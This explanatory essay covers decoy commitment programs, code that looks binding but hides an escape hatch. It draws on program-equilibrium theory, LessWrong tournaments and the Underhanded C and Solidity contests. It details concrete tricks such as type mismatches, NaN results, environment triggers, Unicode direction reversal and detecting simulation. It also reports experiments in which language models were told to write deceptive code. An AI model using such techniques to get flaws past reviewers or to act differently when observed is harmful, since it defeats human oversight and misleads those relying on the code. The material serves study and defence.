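# Underhanded and backdoored code that appears to implement a binding commitment

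## Programs as commitments, and how disclosed code can deceive

A commitment program is a program that its author discloses to others and that will later act for the author. Its purpose is to bind the author to a course of action. Publishing the program can make a promise believable because the counterparty, the person who must decide whether to rely on the promise, can read the instructions instead of taking the author's word.

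The method fails when the program only looks binding. Such a program is a decoy. Its readers think it binds the author, but it leaves the author an escape hatch, which is any hidden or open way to undo the commitment. Some decoys use underhanded code, which is source code that passes inspection while doing something its reader would reject. Others contain a backdoor, a hidden way for someone to make the program depart from its apparent behaviour. Sometimes the published code is faultless and the problem is the machine that runs it, the data it receives, or someone's right to replace it.

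*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe that its maker will follow through. By that definition, a decoy program that convinces them is a credible commitment, even though it will not do what they expect.

### Why a promise is not enough

The usual example of a promise that nobody should believe comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first tried out on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation in 1950, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) recounts. Two players, here Alice and Bob, each choose to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, call traditional, the table looks like this (Alice's payoff first):

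| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So she does better by defecting whatever he does. Bob faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when they would have had 3 each if both had cooperated.

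Suppose Alice tells Bob beforehand that she will cooperate. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give two tests for such a message. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to do what she said. Alice's promise fails both. She wants Bob to cooperate whether or not she means it, since his cooperation raises her payoff from 0 to 3 if she is honest and from 1 to 5 if she isn't. And if he believes her and cooperates, she still gets more by defecting (5) than by cooperating (3). Farrell and Rabin add that real people playing for moderate stakes tend to cooperate if they expect the other player to, so this argument applies to selfish players and is a poor predictor of how real people behave.

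Moving in turns doesn't help either. The encyclopedia quotes David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Whoever gets help first would have no reason to return it, so neither helps the other and both lose their harvests.

Bob couldn't rely on Alice's intention even if he could see straight into her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect a visible intention to last until the moment of action if its owner would gain by dropping it. Bob needs something that will still bind Alice when she would rather it didn't.

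### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, moved the choice up a level. His players do not choose actions. Each submits a program, and the programs choose. He took from John von Neumann the observation that a program is two things at once: a set of instructions for a computer to run, and a file that another program can read. That makes it possible to submit a program like this one (later writers call it CliqueBot):

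```
if my_program == other_program: cooperate
else: defect
```

If both players submit this text, the comparison succeeds and each gets 3. If Alice submits anything else, the comparison fails, Bob's program defects, and she gets 1 at best. So she has no reason to switch, and the two cooperate in a game they play only once.

A program equilibrium is a set of programs, each able to read the others, such that no player gains by submitting a different one. Write p₁, …, pₙ for the programs and Uᵢ for the expected payoff of player i. The condition is that for every player i and every alternative program q,

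Uᵢ(p₁, …, pᵢ, …, pₙ) ≥ Uᵢ(p₁, …, q, …, pₙ),

where q takes the place of pᵢ and everything else stays put. Tennenholtz also proved that such equilibria can deliver far more than cooperation in one game: they reach any payoffs that the players could actually produce and that leave each of them no worse off than the others could force them to be. The idea had forerunners. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, trace it to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and they point out how fragile the text comparison is, since two versions of the program that differ by a trifle will defect on each other.

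The "programs" don't have to be software either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) counts model weights, company bylaws and government constitutions among the devices the theory covers, provided each side can see the other's inner workings.

That proviso is important. In Tennenholtz's setting, one shared computer both compares the programs' texts and runs them, so the text that Bob's program checks is, by assumption, the program that acts for Alice. In a footnote, he imposes a very large loss on any player who submits a faulty program, meaning one that breaks the syntax or fails to pick a definite action. This rule does not cover a program that runs without error but does something its reader failed to foresee. He also notes that the computer need not be the authority that carries out the chosen actions, in which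 case someone else must guarantee that they are carried out.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, make the same assumption explicitly. They write their agents in Python, and each agent consists of a function that acts and a quoted text, called its source, that the opponent reads. They stipulate that the text is a valid copy of the function, but Python does not enforce this. A dishonest author could attach the text of a function that always cooperates to one that always defects.

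In the theory's terms, a decoy is a deviation that the other side does not notice. In the equilibrium argument, Alice gets at most 1 by deviating, because her deviation is visible in the text. If it isn't visible, she gets 5 and Bob gets 0.

### The escrow example

One small program will serve as the running example. Alice and Bob have an agreement that lasts thirty days. To back her side of it, Alice publishes a program that holds her deposit of 100 until day 30 and pays it to Bob if she breaks the agreement. (An arrangement in which a third party holds money until some condition decides who gets it goes by the name of escrow, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments among the existing commitment devices that AI agents might use.) The honest version looks like this:

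```
deposit  = 100              # Alice pays this in on day 0
deadline = 30               # in days

every day:
    if oracle_reports_breach():
        pay(Bob, deposit)
        stop
    if today >= deadline:
        pay(Alice, deposit)
        stop
```

The oracle in the fifth line is a source that reports facts about the outside world to the program, here whether Alice has broken the agreement. Every day the program checks that report first. If there is a breach, it sends the deposit to Bob and ends. Otherwise it checks the date and, from day 30 on, returns the deposit to Alice. No other line moves money, and no line lets anyone alter the deadline, the oracle or the names. Because the program checks for a breach before it checks the date, a breach reported on day 30 sends the deposit to Bob rather than back to Alice.

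The deposit works by changing Alice's payoffs. Suppose it is measured in the same units as the table above, defecting counts as a breach, and the oracle reports it. If Alice defects, she gets 5 − 100 = −95 if Bob cooperates and 1 − 100 = −99 if he defects, compared with 3 and 0 if she cooperates. Any deposit above 2 would have been enough. But if Alice can withdraw the deposit before she defects, the original payoffs apply, and Bob may have given up his own chance to defect in return for nothing.

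Others have proposed the same kind of promise in hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a user could commit a device to a set of rules for a fixed time. Even the user could not revoke this commitment, and other parties could verify it.

### From the published text to the action

Alice publishes source code, the text that programmers write and read. A processor cannot run source code directly, so a program called a compiler usually translates it into an executable, a file of instructions for the machine. People can barely read executables, so Bob will normally read the source code and trust the compiler to translate it correctly.

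Alice could run the executable on her own computer, but then Bob would have to trust that computer. She might instead make the escrow a smart contract, a program that holds assets and moves them by its own rules. It is stored on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep synchronized. The escrow would then not run on a private machine where Alice could swap it for another program. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) identified smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which can inspect each other, as a setting where program equilibrium was becoming relevant.

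Smart contracts can often be changed later. A timelock can reduce the danger by delaying a change for a fixed time, so that others can leave before it takes effect. If Alice had to give seven days' notice before shortening the deadline, Bob would have a week to stop performing his side, though he would still lose the protection he was counting on.

Between the text that Alice publishes and the payment that Bob hopes for, then, six things have to go right:

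1. The text has to contain the right instructions and no other route by which the money can leave.
2. Bob has to understand the text correctly. A line can stand in full view and still mislead him about its effect.
3. The compiler has to produce an executable that does what the source code describes.
4. The machine has to run that executable, and not some other program that Alice prefers.
5. The inputs have to be true. The escrow acts on a report of a breach and on a date, and a false value for either can send the money to the wrong person.
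6. Nobody may have the power to change the program, or anything it depends on, after Bob has read it.

A decoy can work if any one of these fails. *Conditional Recall* (2025) identifies two of these weak points: commitments to source code run into trouble if the other side cannot fully inspect the code or if someone can modify it after inspection.

If Bob is 95 per cent sure of each of the six steps and treats them as independent, he should be only about 74 per cent sure of the whole chain (0.95 to the sixth power). Even that is too optimistic, because it assumes that failures are accidental, and Alice can look for the step he checked least.

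Alice doesn't have to remove all of Bob's doubts. Suppose Bob can either bind himself to cooperate in return or walk away, in which case both get 1. If he binds himself, he gets 3 when Alice's program is genuine and 0 when it is a decoy. He should therefore bind himself if he thinks the program is more than one-third likely to be genuine. At 74 per cent he should accept, even though he will get 0 about one time in four if that estimate is right. He should be far more careful if he could lose more.

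There is a little experimental evidence on programs written to deceive. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the language model Kimi-K2 write programs to play repeated games against each other. They did ten runs of ten rounds, and each copy could read the code its opponent had submitted in the previous round. They told some copies to use deception where it helped, including through the layout or logic of their code. Those copies attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not do much better than their opponents.

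That should give Bob little comfort, because the experiment involved a single model and the copies could deceive only through the program text, which covers just the first two steps in the list. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites the same work as a reason to build practical safeguards wherever commitments depend on reading programs.

### Mistakes, planted flaws and open powers

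Suppose Bob relies on the escrow and the deposit goes back to Alice on day 2. As far as Bob can tell, this could have happened in three different ways.

Alice may have made an honest mistake. For example, the clock in her program might count hours while the deadline of 30 was meant in days, so the program returns her money after 30 hours. Programmers often mix up units, and she may be as surprised as he is.

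Or she planted the flaw. She knew that the clock counted hours, but she wrote 30 and put the comment "in days" next to it. The code can be identical to the code in the innocent story, so Bob can't tell which story is true by reading it. A flaw that can pass for a mistake is attractive to a dishonest author because, if Bob catches it, she can thank him and correct the number, and her only loss is that this attempt failed.

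Any evidence that Alice intended the error is mostly outside the program, such as whether she arranged her own breach for day 3, or tested the program and saw the early payout. The direction of the errors also matters. Honest mistakes can also lock up the author's money or pay the wrong person, so a run of errors that all favour Alice would look suspicious, though Bob could infer very little from one.

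Whether the flaw was accidental or planted hardly affects the safety of the deposit. Alice can use a mistake she discovers on day 1 as easily as one she planted. The difference does affect what Bob does next, because fixing the number is enough to repair an honest program, but an author who planted one flaw may well have planted another.

The remaining possibility is that the program contains a correctly written and correctly labelled line that lets its owner change the deadline, and Alice used it. Bob either read the part about payments and skipped the part headed "administration", or read both and assumed that she would never do such a thing. Alice can truthfully say that she hid nothing. Such powers also have legitimate uses. If the hours-for-days mistake had been genuine, an honest Alice would have needed the power to change the deadline in order to repair it. A program that nobody can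 change keeps its bugs, so Bob has to choose between the risk of a permanent bug and the risk that the owner will misuse the power to make changes.

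## How programs check each other, and which deceptions each check stops

So far Bob has read Alice's program himself. In a program game, his program reads hers and decides what to do without his input. It can compare the text of her program with a trusted text, run her program and copy the result, or look for a mathematical proof of what her program will do. All three methods are hard to deceive in theory, so a decoy has to exploit one of the theory's assumptions.

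### Comparing the texts

CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If Alice adds a hidden line to her copy, the comparison fails, as it would for even one extra character. Misleading names and comments don't help her either, since CliqueBot doesn't interpret them.

This method also rejects an honest program that differs from the reference copy by only a corrected spelling mistake in a comment. A match shows only that the two texts are the same. To use the method on the escrow, Bob would need a reference copy he already trusts, and a copy from Alice would make him no safer.

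An obvious fix is to accept texts that are merely similar. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write programs of this kind, in pairs that had no chance to coordinate, and ran each pair for twenty rounds. Over ten runs the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves, and once both had cooperated in a round they almost always continued to do so (305 times out of 306). But nobody was trying to cheat them. The prompt included rules of thumb such as counting the words for "cooperate" and "defect", or giving very short programs the benefit of the doubt. A very short program that always defects would pass that last test. Changing a single letter can turn a cooperator into a defector, so a check that allows small differences loses the protection CliqueBot got from requiring an exact match.

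### Running the other program

Bob's program could instead run Alice's program and copy whatever it does. If Alice has the same idea, though, his program runs hers, which runs his, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a small dose of unconditional cooperation. The result is the grounded FairBot:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability 0.05:
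        return cooperate
    otherwise:
        return opponent(GroundedFairBot)   # run it, copy its action
```

When two copies meet, each run has a one-in-twenty chance of cooperating outright, so the chain of simulations ends after twenty runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies the move of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate and get 3 each.

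Against a program that always defects, the grounded FairBot gets 0 in one case out of twenty and 1 in the rest, an average of 0.95. Another defector in its place would get 1. The program that always defects gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.20, less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating. Alice can't gain by acting randomly either. If her program cooperates with probability p, and her real run draws fresh random numbers, she expects 1.2 + 2.75p − 0.95p², which increases with p and reaches 3 at p = 1.

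Cooper and colleagues point out that such a program is easy to write and works even on opponents too opaque to prove anything about, such as a large neural network. With three players the program fails, because each simulation would start 1.9 more on average, so their number would keep growing. They fix this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations can go.

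In the formal model, Alice can't write a program that behaves well only when someone is simulating it, because her program receives the same kind of input in a simulated run as in the real one, namely the other programs' texts and some random numbers. Real programs also have clocks, files and network connections, which may let them behave differently in a simulation. If Bob simulates the escrow on day 0, he sees the deposit in place, but he would see the same with a decoy that pays Alice on day 2. He can move the clock forward through all thirty days, but the decoy might depend on something else. Duclaux and colleagues make the general point that under black-box testing, where Bob watches a program's behaviour without seeing inside it, Alice can deviate undetected on every input he didn't test.

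### Searching for a proof

DupocBot, which Critch and colleagues introduced, takes its name from "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation":

```
DupocBot(opponent):
    for each text of at most k characters:
        if the text is a valid proof that
           opponent(DupocBot) == cooperate:
            return cooperate
    return defect
```

A formal proof is a text in which every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a simple program can check it. A proof system is sound if it proves only true statements. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, so if its proof system is sound, it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

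This argument doesn't depend on Alice being honest or writing clearly. Comments and variable names have no effect on what a program does, so they can't help prove anything false about it. A proof can also cover conditions that no simulation included. For the escrow, Bob would want a proof that no sequence of dates and breach reports makes the program pay Alice before day 30. No such proof exists for a decoy that pays her on day 2, however well she hides the line that does it.

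Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. If the statement "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot" has a short enough proof, the program finds the proof and cooperates, which makes the statement true. The proof system can verify this "if provable, then true" claim, and by Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, the statement is then provable. Duclaux and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

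It matters what the program does when its search fails. Critch and colleagues also describe CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), the mirror image of DupocBot. If proofs are limited to ten characters, CupodBot cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. If the limit is a billion, it finds the proof and defects. So Alice can get a decoy past CupodBot just by making it hard to analyse. Doing so would hurt her against DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues show that when the two programs meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit.

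Because DupocBot is cautious, it may fail to recognise that an honest program will cooperate. For example, one program cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, which it identifies by searching for a proof that its opponent's text matches CupodBot's. This program does cooperate with DupocBot, but to confirm that, DupocBot has to prove that the program's search fails. Such a proof may be longer than the search itself, and nobody knows whether it fits within DupocBot's limit. Of the 78 pairings among twelve programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied, 69 have a settled outcome and the other nine depend on this kind of question.

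DupocBot is also impractical, and nobody runs it. Its search for a proof always ends, but even a two-letter alphabet allows about 10³⁰ texts of a hundred characters. Duclaux and colleagues therefore work out each outcome by proving what the programs would do. Real verification tools search far more efficiently, and Bob could ask Alice to supply the proof, so that he would only have to check it.

### Why no check settles every case

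Suppose someone offers Bob a perfect checker. It takes any program, always finishes, and correctly reports whether that program could ever pay Alice early. Alice can then write this (a program can get hold of its own text by a standard trick):

```
if check(this_program) == "never pays Alice early":
    pay(Alice, deposit)              # on day 0
else:
    hold the deposit until day 30
```

The program pays Alice at once if the checker calls it safe, and behaves perfectly if the checker calls it unsafe. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can judge every program correctly. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No method that always finishes can decide such a property correctly for every program.

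That leaves Bob a choice of errors:

| Check | Decoys it accepts | Honest programs it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text match | None, if the reference text is good | Every program with a different text |
| Simulation | Programs that misbehave only under conditions the run did not include | Programs that take too long to run |
| Proof search | None, if the proof system is sound | Programs whose proof is too long, or that have none |

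Rice's theorem is a limited obstacle for Bob because he doesn't need to judge every program. He can reject any program he can't settle and leave Alice to write one that is easier to check. Cooper and colleagues take a similar approach in their construction. They want to know whether a program's action depends on its private random numbers. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for that, so they check whether the program reads those numbers at all. This check wrongly rejects programs that read the numbers and then ignore them, but it never accepts a program whose action depends on them.

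### What the guarantees assume

The formal results leave Alice very little room to deceive a careful checker, because a successful decoy has to break one of their assumptions. Most of these assumptions concern the steps between the published text and the payment: the disclosed text must be the program that runs, the compiler must preserve its meaning, the inputs must be true, nobody may change the program after the check, and someone must carry out the action the program selects. A proof still depends on all of them. If the compiler translates a line differently from how the proof system interprets it, Bob has a valid proof about a different program from the one that runs. And a proof that the escrow pays Bob when the oracle reports a breach doesn't protect him if the oracle fails to report one.

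Relying on a proof adds two assumptions:

- The checker works. Duclaux and colleagues went to great lengths here: Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified their results. AI models wrote most of the 159,000 lines involved, which does no harm because Lean checks every theorem whoever wrote it. A reader still has to trust Lean itself, a library of logic, and ten definitions that fix what the theorems are about.
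- The proved statement is the one that Bob cares about. "Cooperates" is a single output and hard to get wrong. "Never pays Alice before day 30" is also true of a program that pays Alice's cousin on day 2.

To use simulation, Bob must also assume that running Alice's program is harmless. His program has to execute code written by someone who may want to cheat him, and that code may be able to interfere with the program that runs it.

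### When checking is costly or incomplete

In the formal model, checking also doesn't reduce a player's payoff. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other before choosing. They construct equilibria in which the first player is indifferent between simulating and trusting, and the second is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

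In the earlier example, Bob can rely on Alice's program, which gives both players 3 if it is genuine, but gives him 0 and her 5 if it is a decoy. He can also walk away, which gives both 1, or pay 0.1 to find out whether the program is a decoy before deciding. If he always checked, Alice would never send a decoy and he would be wasting his money, but if he never checked, she would always send one. In equilibrium, Bob checks half the time, so a decoy earns Alice an average of (5 + 1) / 2 = 3, the same as an honest program. Alice sends a decoy one time in ten. Checking gains Bob 1 each time it finds a decoy, which averages 0.1 per check and equals the cost of checking.

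Even with a perfect check, some programs will still be decoys if running the check reduces the checker's payoff at all. In this example, the share of decoys equals that reduction, so a reduction of 0.01 would mean only one program in a hundred is a decoy. Bob gets 2.7 on average, which is still much better than walking away. The option to simulate doesn't help both players in every game, and Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether it does is computationally hard in general.

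Bob may also see only part of Alice's program. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability for each program its opponent might be. Their adapted DupocBot adds up the probabilities of the candidates it can prove will cooperate, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen caution threshold. It can now lose to a defector because, although each proof is correct, Alice's actual program may not be one of the candidates the proofs cover.

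If each player can always replace a program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, then the only stable outcomes in pure strategies are provably those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

In the experiments with eight programs, cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. Transparency is the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent that the available information removes. At a caution level of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At a transparency of 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required certainty, cooperation was possible only at full transparency.

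Bob should be wary of applying those thresholds to a dishonest author, because the eight programs were fixed in advance and nobody could write a new one to send a misleading signal. Similarity of code is easier to fake than similarity of behaviour, yet at a caution level of 0.5 it supported cooperation from a transparency of 0.07, half of what similarity of behaviour needed.

### Attempts to detect simulation in the LessWrong tournaments

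In 2013 the discussion site LessWrong held a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs that could read and run each other. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, gave a sample entry that simulated its opponent playing against a program that always cooperates, and cooperated only if the opponent did. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reported 21 entries, of which the top three ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. Their ranking was partly luck, because when a reader ran the tournament another hundred times, entries by participants called Quinn and selbram came first and second on average.

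Quinn's entry was designed to distinguish simulation from real play. It cooperated with the simplest cooperators. Against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected, so an opponent that ran it twice could run out of time. Quinn had heard that some players might delete such delays before simulating a program, and added a timing condition that could be met only if someone had done so. Nobody had, so the condition was never met and did not contribute to Quinn's good result.

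Selbram's entry defected against everyone in the official run, yet it got HonoreDB's program, which was supposed to catch defectors by simulating them, to cooperate. The reason is unclear. HonoreDB guessed that selbram's entry tested whether its opponent could reproduce its own source code exactly. A program that simulates others has to give them a copy of itself, and the first copy typically differed a little from the original, while later copies were identical. The simulating program would then fail the test in real play but pass it inside a simulation. Selbram confirmed the test but said its purpose was to defect against programs that didn't simulate their opponents in any meaningful way. HonoreDB couldn't rule out that the result was luck.

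Another entrant used the same weakness on purpose, with a program that recorded the length of its opponent's code and defected if the length changed from one copy to the next. The entrant credited this trick with many of the games in which the program defected and its opponent cooperated. Another participant realised afterwards that an entry might be able to redefine basic commands of the programming language, even "if", for any program that simulated it, and so perhaps force that program to cooperate.

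In a 2014 tournament with repeated rounds, an entry called DMRB tested whether each opponent simulated other programs. If the opponent did, DMRB played tit-for-tat, copying the opponent's last move. Otherwise, it looked several moves ahead for its best reply.

The entrants were hobbyists, many of them struggling with an unfamiliar language, so the tournaments can't show how often such tricks would work against a serious defence. Simulations were easy to detect, though. Even with no network connection or secret information in the programs, entrants found clues in the timing of a run and in the exact text of a copy.

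### Language models as readers and authors

A fourth way to check a program is to have a language model read it, much as a person would. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this on 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. The programs averaged 76 lines. Each model had to predict whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and the researchers ran the programs to get the right answers.

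The models were tested on three versions of each program: the original, a "masked" one without comments or meaningful class names, and an "obfuscated" one in which random strings replaced nearly all the names. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right on 87.6 per cent of the originals, 88.0 per cent of the masked programs and 84.2 per cent of the obfuscated ones. It made about 29 mistakes on the masked set and 38 on the obfuscated one. Weaker models did much better when told to reason first. Mistral Small was right on 40.2 per cent of the originals when it gave only a yes or no, and on 79.7 per cent when it reasoned first. The models did worse on programs that acted randomly.

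The scores barely fell when the names were removed, which is encouraging because it suggests that the models followed the logic of the code. But removing helpful names is a much milder test than adding misleading ones, and the 239 programs were not written to deceive a reader. The question was also narrow. A program that cooperates for ten rounds and defects in the eleventh counts as cooperative here, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can find a trigger. On the other hand, all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones were available by late 2026. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would miss, and detection of planted flaws needs to be tested separately.

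The same researchers' experiment with deceptive authors used both the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. Some other authors were told only to maximise their score, and others to do so cooperatively. The deceptive authors first wrote a private plan, then turned it into code that was not supposed to reveal it.

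Deception gave no clear advantage. The deceptive authors took some points from the cooperative ones, but so did those told only to maximise their score. The researchers also ran simulations in which the more successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers drove out both other types, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and persist.

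This is weak evidence that reading code protects anyone. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that, when they mostly reacted to how the opponent had played. The count of feints is also hard to interpret, because the language model that counted them could see the private plans, which the opponents could not.

One published example shows how much a finished program could differ from its plan. For the Coin Game, a deceptive author planned to predict its opponent's next move and to hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simple greedy rule but never ran. A comment would describe the program as a slightly improved greedy method. The finished code had no decoy function, and the loop that predicted the opponent's move was in plain view. The comment was also missing, because the instructions for the coding step had ruled out comments.

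## Source code written to mislead its reader

The deceptive author in the Coin Game planned to disguise its trick but left it in plain view. Human programmers are much better at hiding such tricks. In underhanded-code contests, they compete to get a hidden flaw past expert judges, and the organisers then publish the best entries and explain how each one works.

### The Underhanded C Contest

Scott Craver, a professor at Binghamton University, founded the Underhanded C Contest. C is an old and widely used programming language that gives programmers direct control over the computer's memory. In earlier rounds, Craver asked for programs that miscounted votes or skimmed money from payments. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (XcottCraver, 2016), which he posted under his username, gives the rules and results of a round about nuclear disarmament.

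In that task, two countries have agreed to destroy warheads, and each wants to be sure that the other destroys real ones. Inspectors could scan a warhead to measure its gamma-ray spectrum, which shows how much radiation it gives off at each energy. But the spectrum also reveals secrets about the warhead's design, so a program compares the spectrum with a trusted reference and tells the inspectors only "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write a comparison that worked properly, except that the country hosting the inspection could make it answer "yes" to a fake.

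Craver ran this round with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. In the organisation's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, its vice president Page Stoutland warned that such a program could let states "take credit for disarmament without actually disarming". The organisation added that nobody had set standards for writing or reviewing this kind of software.

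Contestants explained their trick in a separate file so that the judges could read the code before the explanation. Short, readable code scored higher because a flaw is harder to hide in it. Making the reader mistake one character for another counted as much as abusing an obscure feature of the language. An entry also earned more points if the flaw, once found, could plausibly pass as an innocent error.

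As *Faking Fissile Material* (Åkesson, 2016) defines the contest, the program should pass a code review, and its author should be able to explain the bad behaviour away as a bug. The need for this excuse probably also makes the flaw harder to catch. The author has to build the flaw from slips that honest programmers make every day, such as a forgotten file or a missing character, so a reader looking for something sinister may find nothing odd.

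### Two files that disagree about a number

The judges received more than 40 entries. Linus Åkesson won with 66 lines of code in three files. His program first checks that the object gives off enough radiation in total. It then smooths both spectra to bring out their peaks and compares the peaks' positions and relative heights.

The flaw concerns the type of number that the program uses. One of Åkesson's files defines the name `float_t` as a number that takes up eight bytes of memory. The file that makes the final comparison doesn't include this definition. It includes a standard system file, which usually defines the same name as a number of four bytes. So one part of the program hands over eight-byte numbers and another part reads them as four-byte numbers. With a spectrum of only four readings, the result would look like this:

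```
handed over:    a          b          c          d
read as:        a'    0    b'    0
```

The comparison stops after four numbers, so it never reaches c and d. With a full spectrum, it ignores the whole right half. It also misreads the rest. The readings are whole numbers below a million, which leave the second half of their eight bytes empty, so every other number comes out as zero. The remaining numbers come out as roughly the eighth root of their true value, as Åkesson explains in his notes for the judges. Two peaks that differ by a factor of 100 appear to differ by a factor of less than two, so the program still detects where a peak is but is barely affected by its height.

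A host country can therefore remove most of the nuclear material from a warhead and leave just enough to produce peaks in the expected places. It can then add another radioactive substance to supply the total radiation that the first check requires. The comparison ignores this substance because its peaks are in the right half of the spectrum.

Åkesson tried this on 1,000 simulated fakes, each containing 10 per cent of the real material. Many failed, but a cheating country could choose the best one. One of his examples passed at any threshold up to 0.72, and his innocent-looking documentation had recommended 0.6. Craver noted that a reader who misses the mismatch between the files will find nothing suspicious in the rest of the code, which is an ordinary implementation of a standard method.

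### Undefined numbers

About a third of the entries relied on a different trick. When a C program calculates something that has no answer, such as zero divided by zero, it can get a special value called NaN, for "not a number". Further calculations with NaN usually give NaN again, and a test such as "is this less than 5?" comes out false. Suppose a detector ends like this:

```
if score < threshold: return no
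else:                 return yes
```

If the score is NaN, the test in the first line is false and the detector returns "yes". The author only has to make sure that some fake produces a NaN. Peter Eastman's program, for example, subtracts the normal background radiation from each reading and replaces negative results with zero. If an object never rises above the background, all its readings become zero, the program divides zero by zero, and the object passes.

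Most of these entries did not reach the judges' shortlist. C programmers are wary of dividing by zero, so a division without a safety check draws attention. Michael Dunphy included a check but left out a single character, so the check set a private copy of the error flag instead of the one the rest of the program used. Philipp Klenze used a respectable statistical formula that breaks down once a single reading reaches 1,686. A host country could produce such a reading with a short-lived radioactive substance or an X-ray device hidden in the fake. The judges named Klenze a runner-up.

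### Data triggers and environment triggers

A trigger is the input or circumstance that sets off a program's hidden behaviour. Craver and the other judges called a flaw data-triggered if a certain kind of spectrum sets it off, as in Klenze's program. They called it environment-triggered if the trigger is something about the computer itself. Several entries used triggers of this second kind:

| Entrant | What the host country changes | What happens |
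|---|---|---|
| Ghislain Lemaur | The owner of a log file, to a user with a five-digit number | An overlong log message overwrites part of a number in the comparison, which can then produce a NaN |
| Stephen Oman | The system clock, during the scan | The scan seems to end before it starts, so all readings turn negative and the object passes |
| Sarah Newman and S. Gilles, in separate entries | The number of available processors, during the calculation | The hidden behaviour starts |

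The judges preferred data triggers, which require no further assumptions about what the host can do to the computer. But they did not dismiss other triggers as unrealistic, because inspection experts had told them that nobody could completely rule out such tampering, given who has physical custody of the machines.

Bob should look for both kinds of trigger. To find a data trigger, he can work through the inputs Alice's program is supposed to receive. He is unlikely to think of a log file's owner as an input, so he also has to ask what else the program depends on.

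Even a faithful test run can miss a trigger. Gregory Stewart's program works correctly at first, but it fails to release most of the memory it uses. When its reserve of memory runs out, it replaces nearly all the readings with zeros, which always match. To cause this, the host country only has to ask for enough repeat tests, and under the rules a warhead might need several.

### False timelocks in the Solidity contests

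Solidity is a language for writing smart contracts on Ethereum. Nick Johnson organised the first Underhanded Solidity Contest in 2017, and *The Underhanded Solidity Contest is back!* (Heintel, 2020) announced its revival. The new contest's theme was upgrades, meaning changes to a contract's code, which many contracts let a single account make at will. Contestants had to write an upgrade mechanism that appeared to remove this power but secretly left one account in control.

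*Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest* (Heintel, 2020) reports that sixteen entries qualified. Robert M C Forster won with a simple timelock in which the owner proposes new code that takes effect a month later. His program stores the date of the change as a month and a day, and swaps the two without the reader noticing.

The swap relies on invisible characters. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so Unicode, the standard for digital text, includes characters that change the direction in which text is displayed. If one of these precedes the letters "abc", the screen shows "cba". Solidity doesn't allow such characters in code but accepted them in comments, which the compiler ignores. A Solidity comment can open with `/*` and close with `*/`, which is `/*` reversed, so the marks still look correct when the text runs backwards. Forster used this to end a comment inside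 the reversed text and continue with real code. The screen shows that code in the wrong order, so the day appears where the compiler reads the month.

The same trick could release Alice's deposit immediately if her escrow stored its deadline as a day and a month. Suppose she deposits the 100 on 10 November, so that day 30 is 10 December. Bob sees that date on his screen, but the program uses 12 October, which has already passed, and returns the deposit on day 0.

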